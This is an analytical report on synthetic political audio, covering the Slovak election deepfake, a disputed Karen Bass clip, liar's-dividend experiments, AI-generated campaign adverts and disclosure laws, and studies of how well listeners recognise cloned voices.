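The script gave listeners reasons to overlook the recording's oddities. In the translation published in *Fake Voices of Europe*, a case study by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper *taz*, the supposed Tódová worries about the crowd around them, which would explain the poor sound. The conversation stops when the supposed Šimečka mentions an incoming call. The video also had subtitles because the words were hard to make out.

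"It's my words, but not my sentences," Tódová said in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). A few days earlier, another fake had portrayed Šimečka as planning to double the price of beer.

### From a hidden account to Facebook

Most of what is known about how the clip spread comes from IPI and from Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*.

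| Time on 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 a.m. | Somebody creates the video file, according to data that Telegram preserved |
| 12:05 p.m. | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwards it to his public Telegram channel |
| About 3:05 p.m. | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 3:20 p.m. | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 3:45 p.m. | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
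| 3:58 p.m. | *Denník N* announces that the video is a hoax |
| About 4 p.m. | The clip spreads through TikTok and mailing lists |
| 4:41 p.m. | Slovak police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election |
| 9:51 p.m. | AFP publishes its analysis |

Harabin forwarded the clip from a private account called "Gabika Ha", its earliest publicly known source. He had forwarded that account's posts 27 times before. He told Kőváry Sólymos that he didn't remember sharing anything like the clip, and hung up when she asked who owned the account. Marček said he received about 300 messages and emails and posted what he liked.

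The clip became public on Telegram, but most of its audience was on Facebook. Harabin's post had just over 13,000 views and Marček's two posts had about 50,000. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker on the case, put the total at more than 100,000, plus another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. Tomáš Kriššák, who works for a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, told The Times that hundreds of thousands of people had heard it. Barca's figure is based on visible counts, which leave out emails and private messages, so the real audience may well have been larger.

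Researchers had trouble tracking the clip even on Facebook. They used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that covered pages, public groups and verified profiles, and found only 20 posts about the video in the last week of September. Most of the sharing took place on ordinary personal profiles, which the tool didn't cover.

On the same morning, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a victory for Šimečka's party. According to IPI's timeline, a Russian state news agency reported this at 11:43 Moscow time. That was 10:43 in Bratislava, 39 minutes after the video file was created. Whoever made it can't have taken the idea from that report, but could have known of the accusation in advance or seen an earlier version. Daniel Milo, who led the Slovak interior ministry's centre for countering hybrid threats, saw similarities between the accusation and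 the video but said his team couldn't prove a connection.

### Replying during the election silence

The clip appeared just as Slovakia's pre-election silence began. During the 48 hours before a vote, news outlets must stop covering the election and politicians must stay silent about it. The magazine WIRED, quoted in Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, concluded that the rule made the clip hard to debunk widely.

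The rule didn't prevent all replies. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reported that Šimečka called the recording a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense" on X. *Denník N* posted its denial 53 minutes after Marček put the clip on Facebook, but almost four hours after Harabin's Telegram post. The silence probably did more to limit coverage on television and in print, where people who had received the clip by email might have learned that it was fake. It did little in practice to stop people forwarding the clip.

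AFP took about six hours to publish its analysis. Barca knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio, so he consulted specialists and listed the moments when the intonation and melody of the speech sounded unnatural. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech investigative site investigace.cz, also judged the clip inauthentic, but he couldn't tell whether its maker had altered a performance or generated the speech with a trained model. The evidence against the recording consisted of audible flaws, expert opinion and denials from both supposed speakers, and it didn't show who made the clip or with what software.

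Meta's rules on manipulated media were also badly suited to the clip because, according to WIRED, they covered videos edited to make a person appear to say something, but not audio. Facebook still marked Marček's post as false through its separate fact-checking programme once AFP had published. The post was still up nearly six weeks later. After a warning from the Slovak media regulator, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok blocked or deleted other copies, but the clip remained on Telegram.

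Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI that the damage is done within hours, while the response takes days. In this case the first responses also came within hours, but each applied to only one platform or post. In January 2024 a prosecutor refused to open an investigation. According to Tódová, this was because the video showed no recognisable crime.

### Did the clip decide the election?

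Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote. Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated in its subtitle that a digitally altered video "swung" the result.

Much of the suspicion arose because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so any effect of the clip on their votes should have shown up in the exit polls as well as in the count. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) offers a better explanation: many Fico supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to answer them.

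Fico's victory also wasn't a surprise. On the evening before the vote, Russian state television reported forecasts of 18% to 25% for Smer and 15% to 20% for Progressive Slovakia, according to the transcript IPI published. Both parties' results fell within those ranges, though the ranges are wide and the channel favoured Fico.

The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. If about three million people voted, a gap of five percentage points is roughly 150,000 votes. Each person who switches from the leading party to the other narrows the gap by two votes, so the clip would have needed to move about 75,000 people directly from Šimečka to Fico. That is more than half of the roughly 130,000 views AFP knew about, and some of those views must have come from people who already supported Fico or were watching a second time.

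De Nadal and Jančárik point to conditions that favoured Fico long before the clip appeared. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, many felt an old cultural tie to Russia, and public support for Ukraine was weakening. These conditions show that Fico could have won without the clip, but they don't measure the clip's effect. Some of them would also have made a story about vote-buying easier to believe. More than half the population already accepted false stories about election manipulation, and De Nadal and Jančárik write that it is hard to imagine more fertile ground for the deepfake.

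A clip can also affect turnout without changing anyone's mind. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK told The Times that the fakes may have mobilised Šimečka's opponents. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi argues that the clip played a key role in Fico's success, but describes the analysis as speculative because data were lacking. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, said the party's own analysis showed it doing better among undecided voters in the final days, even though the party had an obvious reason to blame the fake for its defeat.

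Later research gives more ordinary reasons for the result. Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025), in *A Narrow Path to Victory*, used a survey from the days after the election and found that Smer's messages about strong leadership, and its policies for particular groups, had appealed to voters. They also stress that even after finishing first, Fico needed coalition partners to take office, one of which got into parliament only because of how the electoral system worked. The clip may have moved some votes, but the evidence gives no good reason to think it changed the winner.

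### Twenty-three seconds attributed to Karen Bass

On Thursday 3 December 2026, a 23-second recording appeared on VeniceIntel, a social media page about local crime and fraud in California. In it, a voice like Bass's says "Los Angeles can afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks" because newly arrived illegal immigrants will replace them. The clip starts partway through a sentence about University of California campuses, as if cut from a longer conversation.

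John Alle, founder of a local group, the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said that several AI tools had verified it, according to MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts ‘AI-Generated’ Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). By Friday morning it had reached political websites. *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026) called the audio "alleged" but treated Bass's lack of reply as news, less than two days after the clip surfaced. *“They’ll just get replaced.” Karen Bass caught on audio* (Mark, 2026), posted at 9:33 a.m. Los Angeles time, presented it without qualification as "leaked whistleblower audio".

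Bass replied the same day. "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated," she said in a statement that Newsroom America published at 2:56 p.m. Los Angeles time in *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026). She called the remarks deeply offensive and asked people to check the source of information before sharing it. Her team also posted a warning on social media, but didn't say which clip it meant or where it came from. Leaving out these details avoids publicising the clip further, but people who had already heard it might not have realised the warning was about it.

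Alle's statement that AI had verified the clip adds very little evidence. In MyNewsLA's account, he doesn't name the tools or give their results, so nobody can repeat the test. Detectors also make mistakes, and a clip without synthetic speech could still feature a human impersonator or be misleadingly cut. Mark describes a whistleblower but doesn't give a name or date, or explain how the person obtained the recording.

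Bass's denial has limits too, since neither her statement nor the MyNewsLA report mentions a forensic examination of the sound. But she can hardly prove that she never said something in an unidentified conversation on an unknown date. If the clip is genuine, the people promoting it are better placed to provide evidence. They could publish the original file or a longer section, and say when the conversation took place and who else was there. On the evidence in these reports, the anonymous 23-second clip remains unverified and is a poor basis for believing that Bass made the remark.

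### Why a supposed leak is hard to disprove

Because both conversations were supposedly private, archives of public speeches don't help verify the recordings. A search for the Bass remark could find nothing even if she said it in private.

Listeners also expect a secret recording to sound bad. A phone hidden in a pocket or left on a table would record muffled speech and background noise, which can hide the unnatural intonation that AFP listened for. Someone faking a speech in parliament would have to match the clean sound of the official recording. A very short clip is also easier to fake convincingly, since 23 seconds contain few sentences in which the rhythm or accent could go wrong.

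Supposed leaked recordings usually concern something people are already arguing about. A survey found that up to 54% of Slovak voters feared election fraud, and several parties had campaigned on it. In Los Angeles, the clip concerned immigration and low-paid work. A listener who already suspects a politician of holding such views may find it natural that she expresses them only in private.

A denial does little to settle whether a recording is real, because a dishonest politician can make one as easily as an honest one. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real. His case shows why listeners can't rely on a denial alone, though it has no bearing on whether Bass is telling the truth. The denials in Slovakia carried somewhat more weight because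 both supposed participants in the conversation rejected it, but each had an interest in doing so.

### Testing the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain from dismissing true stories as fake. Its five survey experiments involved 15,287 American adults and ran between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was in office or running for it.

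In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a story based on its transcript. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three responses from the politician:

- silence;
- a claim that the story was fake, stressing how hard it has become to know what is true;
- a claim that the story was fake, blaming political opponents.

Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

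| Experiment | Format of the scandal | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No significant gain | 0.14 |

False claims of fakery helped politicians when the scandal was reported in text. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no response from the politician said they wouldn't support that person. Among those who also read a false claim of fakery, the share was between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

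A separate experiment compared the claim stressing uncertainty with an apology and a plain denial. Claiming that the story was fake gained the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than the plain denial, so mentioning fake news may add little to an ordinary lie. In another experiment, the team found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

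It is less clear that the politicians succeeded by changing what people believed. Most of the experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal. The last one asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%. People may also have rewarded the politician for fighting back.

### Does the effect hold for recordings?

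False denials brought no significant gain in three of the four tests with video. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then, only 8% of participants said they had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. Schiff and colleagues couldn't tell which of these changes mattered, or whether the two groups of participants differed in some other way.

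The comparison between text and video also has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. Politicians responding to a video said somebody had made a deepfake, while those responding to a text story said the story was untrue. Some participants may have found the deepfake claim harder to believe because a deepfake takes effort to make.

No group in the study heard a scandal as audio alone, so the results don't directly cover clips like those in Slovakia and Los Angeles. A recorded voice is more direct evidence than a written quotation, but it lacks the face and surroundings that help make video convincing. The false claim might therefore work better against audio than against video. The experiments also took place before downloadable software made convincing voice clones easy to produce, so a politician who blames AI today has a more believable excuse.

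A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), suggests that politicians may now succeed in discrediting genuine audiovisual evidence by calling it fake. Growing familiarity with AI could explain the difference from the earlier results, but so could differences between the experiments.

If people tend to trust a recording over a politician who falsely calls it a deepfake, they may also trust a fake recording over a politician who truthfully denies it. If somebody faked the Bass clip, her denial could fail for the same reason that false denials failed against video in 2021.

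A politician can also benefit by treating a fake as genuine. De Nadal and Jančárik note that Fico stayed silent about the Slovak clip while other politicians shared it. Anyone who shares such a recording can later say it seemed real, and the better the fake, the easier that claim is to believe.

### Corrections, labels and community notes

Experiments show that fakes can harm a politician and that a correction can undo the harm under favourable conditions. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade deepfake videos with synthetic audio and plain text among 443 people. The videos gave some participants false memories of invented scandals and in some cases reduced how willing they said they were to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers told participants afterwards that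 the material was false and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories.

In a 2021 experiment, more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. The American fake used artificial audio to make Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the people who had attacked the Capitol. The fakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised that the videos weren't real, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*. Labelling a clip as fake may therefore not undo all the harm, even when viewers believe the label.

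In a laboratory, researchers also know exactly who saw the fake and can give each of them the correction, which platforms can't do. In Slovakia, *Denník N* could reach its own followers, who were probably among the people least likely to believe the clip. Tódová thought that her readers had recognised the fake but that people who voted for Smer or the far-right party Republika believed it. This is her impression, not a survey result, but it is consistent with Kriššák finding the clip mainly in Telegram channels that usually carried material supporting Fico's party.

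It is unclear how well Facebook's label worked in the Slovak case, because the published figures for Marček's posts, which gathered about 50,000 views, don't separate views before the label from those after it. Measuring its effect would require hourly view counts and, ideally, a comparison with similar unlabelled posts. AFP published almost seven hours after Marček's post, which suggests that the label came too late for many viewers. The label also didn't reach people who received the clip by email or on Telegram.

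With community notes, users write the corrections themselves. On X, volunteers propose notes and rate each other's proposals, and the platform shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to label the other's posts at will, but it also delays notes until the raters agree.

Such agreement is easier to reach when somebody can link to the original recording. A note on the slowed Pelosi video could have linked to C-SPAN's footage, which people of any party could check. For the Bass clip, volunteers could write that she denied it and that nobody had named a source for the recording. Those who distrust Bass would have little reason to accept her denial, but they might agree to a note stating only that the clip's origin was unknown.

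## Synthetic speech in American campaign adverts, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 American candidates, party committees and outside groups openly published adverts that used AI to make an opponent appear to speak. Some of these adverts repeated the opponent's real words, others used invented ones, and several mixed the two. Campaign adverts usually carry their sponsor's name, whereas nobody has identified the maker of the Slovak clip, and the recording attributed to Karen Bass came from an anonymous source.

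### Real words in a synthetic voice

On 17 October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted an advert in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". The real Schumer had said this to Punchbowl News, which published it as text, while explaining why he thought Democrats were winning the healthcare argument behind the shutdown. The advert made him seem to be enjoying the shutdown itself. A small label in a corner disclosed the use of AI. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, replied to critics that "AI is here and not going anywhere".

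Her reply defends using the technology, but the stronger objection is to how the committee used the quotation. A printed leaflet could have taken the same six words out of context, but its readers would know that an opponent chose them. The video looks like footage of Schumer gloating, although the NRSC created the grin and the tone of voice.

A Democratic donor had used the same technique a year earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that adverts in North Carolina used an AI-generated voice of Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor, to repeat outlandish remarks he had really made elsewhere.

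In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The synthetic Talarico reads out his old social media posts and comments on them. Anyone can check the posts, but the real Talarico never made the comments. The advert carried an "AI GENERATED" label that critics called easy to miss, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*.

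In the autumn, the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an advert that shows Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis and saying that in the beginning "God was nonbinary". Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the advert reuses remarks Talarico really made but puts them in an unbelievable setting. A notice appears after 20 seconds: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." It doesn't mention the voice or identify which words are quotations. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), FactCheck.org found that a Paxton advert that made heavy use of AI included phrases Talarico had never said. Viewers who know that some of the lines are real may well assume that the rest are too.

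Talarico replied with adverts of his own. In one, he walks past televisions playing the fake versions of him and denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party. Another carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

### Invented words and the parody defence

The campaign of Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, posted what sounds like a radio advert for the re-election of the Democratic governor, Maura Healey. In it, an AI version of Healey's voice reads an entirely invented script disparaging her own administration (NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026)). The campaign called the advert parody, according to Axios' *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races* (2026).

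The joke works if listeners realise that no governor would pay for such an advert. Some will, but the format closely imitates a real campaign advert, and somebody who hears ten seconds of it may notice only that Healey seems to be admitting to a failure.

In Pennsylvania, the campaign of Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, similarly defended an AI-generated picture of the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro. It shows him in front of the Hollywood sign with a placard that reads "Newsom Shapiro 2028", which attributes a presidential ambition to him without using his voice. *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks* (Huangpu, 2026) quotes a Garrity spokesman as saying that the image was parody and "clearly not a real photo of the Governor". He added that the campaign's policy was not to produce anything that would mislead viewers into thinking something was real. Shapiro's spokesman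 said the picture showed Garrity's "tenuous grasp on reality".

The Hollywood picture probably misled few people, but WPSU (2025) judged that some of Garrity's other AI posts about Shapiro could fool a casual viewer. Under a policy like hers, the campaign decides which fakes are obvious, and the people who made a fake can't easily judge how it looks to somebody scrolling past.

A July 2026 advert is a safer example of satire. It shows Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that chooses Xavier Becerra as his successor. Newsom says the machine was "created to make sure that nothing ever changes", according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). The words are as false as those in the Healey advert, but the robot makes it clear that this isn't a news clip. There are fewer ways to make satire clear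 with sound alone.

### The voice of "Nithya Raman Realty"

In October 2026, signs in Los Angeles advertised a phone number for "Nithya Raman Realty". Raman, a city council member, was running for mayor against Bass. Callers heard an AI-generated voice speaking in the first person as Raman. When a television station called, the voice said, "I'm as imaginary as my campaign promises."

The sponsor was Thrive LA, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate) that supported Bass. On 26 October Raman's campaign complained to the state's campaign regulator and the city's ethics commission. Her spokeswoman, quoted in IANS's *Indian American Nithya Raman faces DSA rift* (2026), accused the group of "cloning Nithya's voice, manufacturing her words, and hiding who is paying for it". Thrive LA's executive director, Ana Dahan, called the line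 political satire protected by the First Amendment and said, "Nobody would believe it's a real human being." Neither body had ruled by 28 October, six days before the election.

Dahan's defence is fairly strong for the one sentence that the press quoted. No candidate would call her own promises imaginary, and the word also suggests that the speaker isn't real. The defence is weaker if callers heard more plausible statements first. It also doesn't address the complaint about payment, since a satirist can say who is paying without spoiling the joke. Because voters rang the line themselves, Raman could not rely on the consent rules for robocalls.

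California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which received the state complaint, says an advert made entirely with AI needs a disclosure if it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". An advert that uses an altered recording needs one if the change would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of the original. Colour correction and cropping don't require a disclosure.

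FPPC staff illustrated a newer regulation with an invented candidate called Smith. In their example, an advert needs a disclosure because it uses realistic AI-generated audio of Smith saying "I voted to raise taxes five times", which Smith never said. The Raman line sounds less like a believable confession than Smith's does. The dispute is therefore mainly about how callers would understand the recording, and a perfect copy of Raman's voice wouldn't settle it.

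### How common these adverts are

The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By 11 October 2026 it had found 220 adverts made at least partly with AI, which advertisers had spent more than $137 million to show. It had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 election cycle, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

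These figures include adverts with AI-made pictures and scenes as well as those with faked speech, so they don't measure how common synthetic speech is. One advert from the governor's race in Maine, for instance, shows a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. The project hasn't said how many of the 220 adverts contain a cloned voice.

The number of adverts grew from 33 in the first count, in May, to 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at $187 million. That is less than 2% of all spending on campaign adverts, which the tracking firm AdImpact estimated in October at more than $10 billion.

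Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the adverts in the October count and Democrats for 12%, or about 26. Independent candidates and issue groups paid for the rest. Republicans spent about $120 million, or 88% of the total. Deck reports that 90% of the adverts in the final count came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that may be their share of spending. The researchers would have had to find at least 200 more adverts, all Republican, to raise the Republican share of adverts from 81% to 90%.

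The Wesleyan Media Project's researchers searched for adverts with AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals in their own tracking. In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the project's co-director Michael Franz says that they catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. A cloned voice reading a plausible sentence over ordinary pictures is easy to miss. Only 27% of the adverts they found carried a disclaimer, and the share among all adverts using AI is probably lower, because a disclaimer makes an advert easier to find.

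Democrats and independents have used the technology too, though less often. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor, ran as an independent for mayor of New York in 2025. He had to explain an AI-made video, which his campaign posted and soon deleted, in which supposed criminals endorsed his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. The Raman phone line came from supporters of a Democratic mayor, and Raman is also a Democrat.

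Campaigns were more cautious until recently. A November 2025 study found that they feared a backlash from the press and public, according to PolitiFact. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the site that the Trump administration's use of AI imagery had helped make it normal. But in a survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Greenwood reports that 84% also objected to a campaign generating its own candidate's voice, so many people seem to dislike the method even when the person being imitated consents.

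### What American law requires

No federal law specifically addresses AI in campaign adverts. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules, because federal law already bans "fraudulent misrepresentation". That ban is aimed mainly at people who pretend to speak on behalf of another candidate or party, so it applies poorly to an advert that names its real sponsor, as the NRSC's did. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own adverts, although they may refuse adverts from outside groups.

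The states have done more. Citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, Connecticut Public (2026) reported in February that 26 states had rules on campaign deepfakes, and Greenwood reported in October that 30 required some form of disclaimer. Most of these laws allow deepfakes if the sponsor labels them. A few states, including Minnesota and Texas, ban political deepfakes for a period before an election.

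The Texas ban is narrow. The 2019 law makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to make a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election, if the maker intends to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result (KEYT). The NRSC released its Talarico video in March, long before that period began. An advert shown in late October would fall within it, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent to deceive, which even a late or faint label makes harder. The law refers to video, so it seems not to cover a cloned voice in a radio advert. A bill to add a disclosure requirement failed in 2025.

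Pennsylvania has no rule on AI in elections. The state House unanimously passed a bill that would let candidates sue over deepfakes distributed within 90 days of an election, unless the content disclosed the use of AI. In March 2026 the bill was waiting in a Senate committee. A separate Pennsylvania law makes it a felony to use a cloned voice to defraud or injure someone (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*), but it is better suited to scams than to attack adverts, which don't take anyone's money.

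### The Kohls rulings and the argument over satire

California passed three laws on the subject in September 2024. The first let people sue over materially deceptive election content, and the second required large platforms to remove or label it. The third requires political committees to disclose AI in their own adverts. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, challenged the first two laws, and the satirical site the Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X joined the litigation.

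Judge John Mendez ruled against both California laws in August 2025. He held that the law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, and that the law on deceptive content violated the First Amendment. American courts allow the government to restrict political speech because of its content only if it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in honest elections, but thought it could pursue that interest through fact-checking, replies from the people attacked, and existing laws, such as those against defamation.

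The labelling rule for parody also failed. It required a label at least as large as the largest text in the video, which in Kohls's case would have filled the screen. But when Mendez first blocked the law in October 2024, he left in place, for the time being, the requirement for a spoken disclosure in audio-only messages. He thus treated a short announcement as a much smaller burden than a label that covers the picture.

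The third law wasn't part of the case, and the FPPC still enforces it. Raman's complaint cites state laws on deceptive election media and AI disclosure. The disclosure claim looks safer, because the deceptive-media claim may run into the same free-speech problem.

Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, where a federal judge in January 2025 denied a request from him and a state legislator to suspend the state's ban. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

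Those who want stricter rules argue that a cloned voice is harder for voters to discount than an ordinary lie. If Paxton says that Talarico holds an absurd belief, voters can discount the claim because it comes from an opponent, but if they hear it in Talarico's voice, it seems to come from Talarico himself. Talarico then has to spend time and money denying things he never said. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the public increasingly doubts what elite institutions present as fact, and that AI adds to this wider problem.

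Free-speech advocates have a good argument against broad bans. Satirists have long put invented words in politicians' mouths, and a law that depends on whether content is "materially deceptive" leaves officials to decide whether a joke is clear enough, even though they may be allies of the politician being mocked. The threat of a lawsuit may stop a small satirist like Kohls, even if he would eventually win.

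This answer is much weaker against disclosure requirements for professional campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center's brief in Kohls's case (2025) cites *Buckley v. Valeo* and *Citizens United*, two Supreme Court decisions that struck down limits on political spending but upheld disclosure requirements. A party committee can easily add a sentence to its advert, and the Schumer and Talarico videos would have made the same attack with a larger label. If a clear label would ruin an advert, the advert probably depends on viewers mistaking it for a real recording.

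### Labels in the European Union, China and India

Other governments have imposed broader labelling duties, which aren't limited to elections.

- **European Union.** Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, including a voice clone, to disclose it. For evidently satirical or artistic works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment of the work.
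- **China.** Rules in force since September 2025 require a label that people can notice and a second one in the file's data. For sound, the first label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code. Platforms have to look for the hidden label and mark suspected AI content themselves.
- **India.** Since February 2026 synthetic audio has had to begin with a prominent spoken disclosure. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

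The European exception for satire would suit the Newsom advert, whose makers could put a notice in the closing credits. The Indian rule suits the Healey advert better, because listeners would know about the AI before hearing her voice, though this would also weaken the joke. China and India forbid removing labels, which addresses a weakness of American disclaimers, but a spoken notice at the start is still easy to cut off. The American state laws mostly leave labelling to the advert's sponsor, who has the least reason to make the label noticeable.

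### What labels do to viewers

A label can work only if people notice it, and even then it may not remove the impression the advert leaves. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and explicitly warned some of them that it was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but even participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The study didn't involve politicians, about whom voters usually have opinions already. But its warning was much clearer than faint text in the corner of an advert, so the result gives little reason to expect campaign labels to work better.

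Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested news headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Sound may work differently from text, but the "AI generated" label on the Schumer advert, though accurate, could lead viewers to think that Schumer never said the words. A more useful notice would explain that the video uses a fake recording of a real quotation.

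In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 Americans adverts for fictional candidates, some with the disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require. The disclaimers mainly hurt the candidate who had made the advert, whom viewers found less trustworthy and less appealing. On attack adverts, the disclaimers harmed the attacker more than they repaired the reputation of the person attacked.

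The effect may be smaller for well-known politicians, since people already have a view of both sides. Still, the effect would help explain why Talarico advertised that humans had made his video, and why so few sponsors use a disclaimer. A campaign may lose support by labelling a fake, but leaving the label off risks a penalty only in some states, and usually after the votes have been counted.

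## Listening tests: how well people recognise a cloned voice

People who hear an unlabelled cloned voice may judge its naturalness, meaning whether it sounds human, or its identity, meaning whether it sounds like a particular person. A clone of a senator could sound entirely human but like somebody else, or unmistakably like the senator but slightly mechanical. Reports that clones "fool" people often leave out which of the two the researchers tested.

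### Does it sound human?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested judgements of naturalness and identity on separate groups totalling 604 listeners. They used recordings of 220 Americans reading sentences aloud and answering open questions. They cloned each speaker's voice from the first two recordings with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the Biden robocall, and had the clone speak the words of that speaker's remaining recordings.

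In the naturalness test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. The clips lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Guessing would score 50%, so they heard some difference, but about one in five listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

This level of accuracy is little help on social media, where most recordings are presumably genuine. Suppose one political clip in a hundred is fake. Out of 1,000 clips, a typical listener from this test would catch six of the ten fakes but would also call about 323 of the 990 genuine recordings fake. Fewer than 2% of the clips the listener called fake would actually be fake.

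Listeners did even worse in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues' *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Fifty people in Britain heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, each reading one sentence. They judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human.

Some people answer "human" more readily than others, so the researchers also calculated sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices that a listener calls human and F is the share of clones that the listener calls human. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A listener who can't tell real voices from clones scores zero, however often they answer "human". The average was 0.10, too close to zero to rule out chance. A second experiment with 50 new listeners gave 0.13, which was just large enough to be statistically significant.

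The second experiment also included AI voices that don't imitate anyone. Listeners judged only 39% of these voices to be human, compared with 70% of the clones. Copying a real person therefore seems to make synthetic speech sound more natural, at least with this company's software.

Lavan and colleagues gave the clones favourable conditions. They used about four minutes of each person's speech, regenerated clips with audible faults, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. Someone making a fake could take similar care. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), current systems can sound very natural but are less predictable and less stable than older methods. A forger can compensate by making several versions and publishing the best one.

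### Doubting real voices

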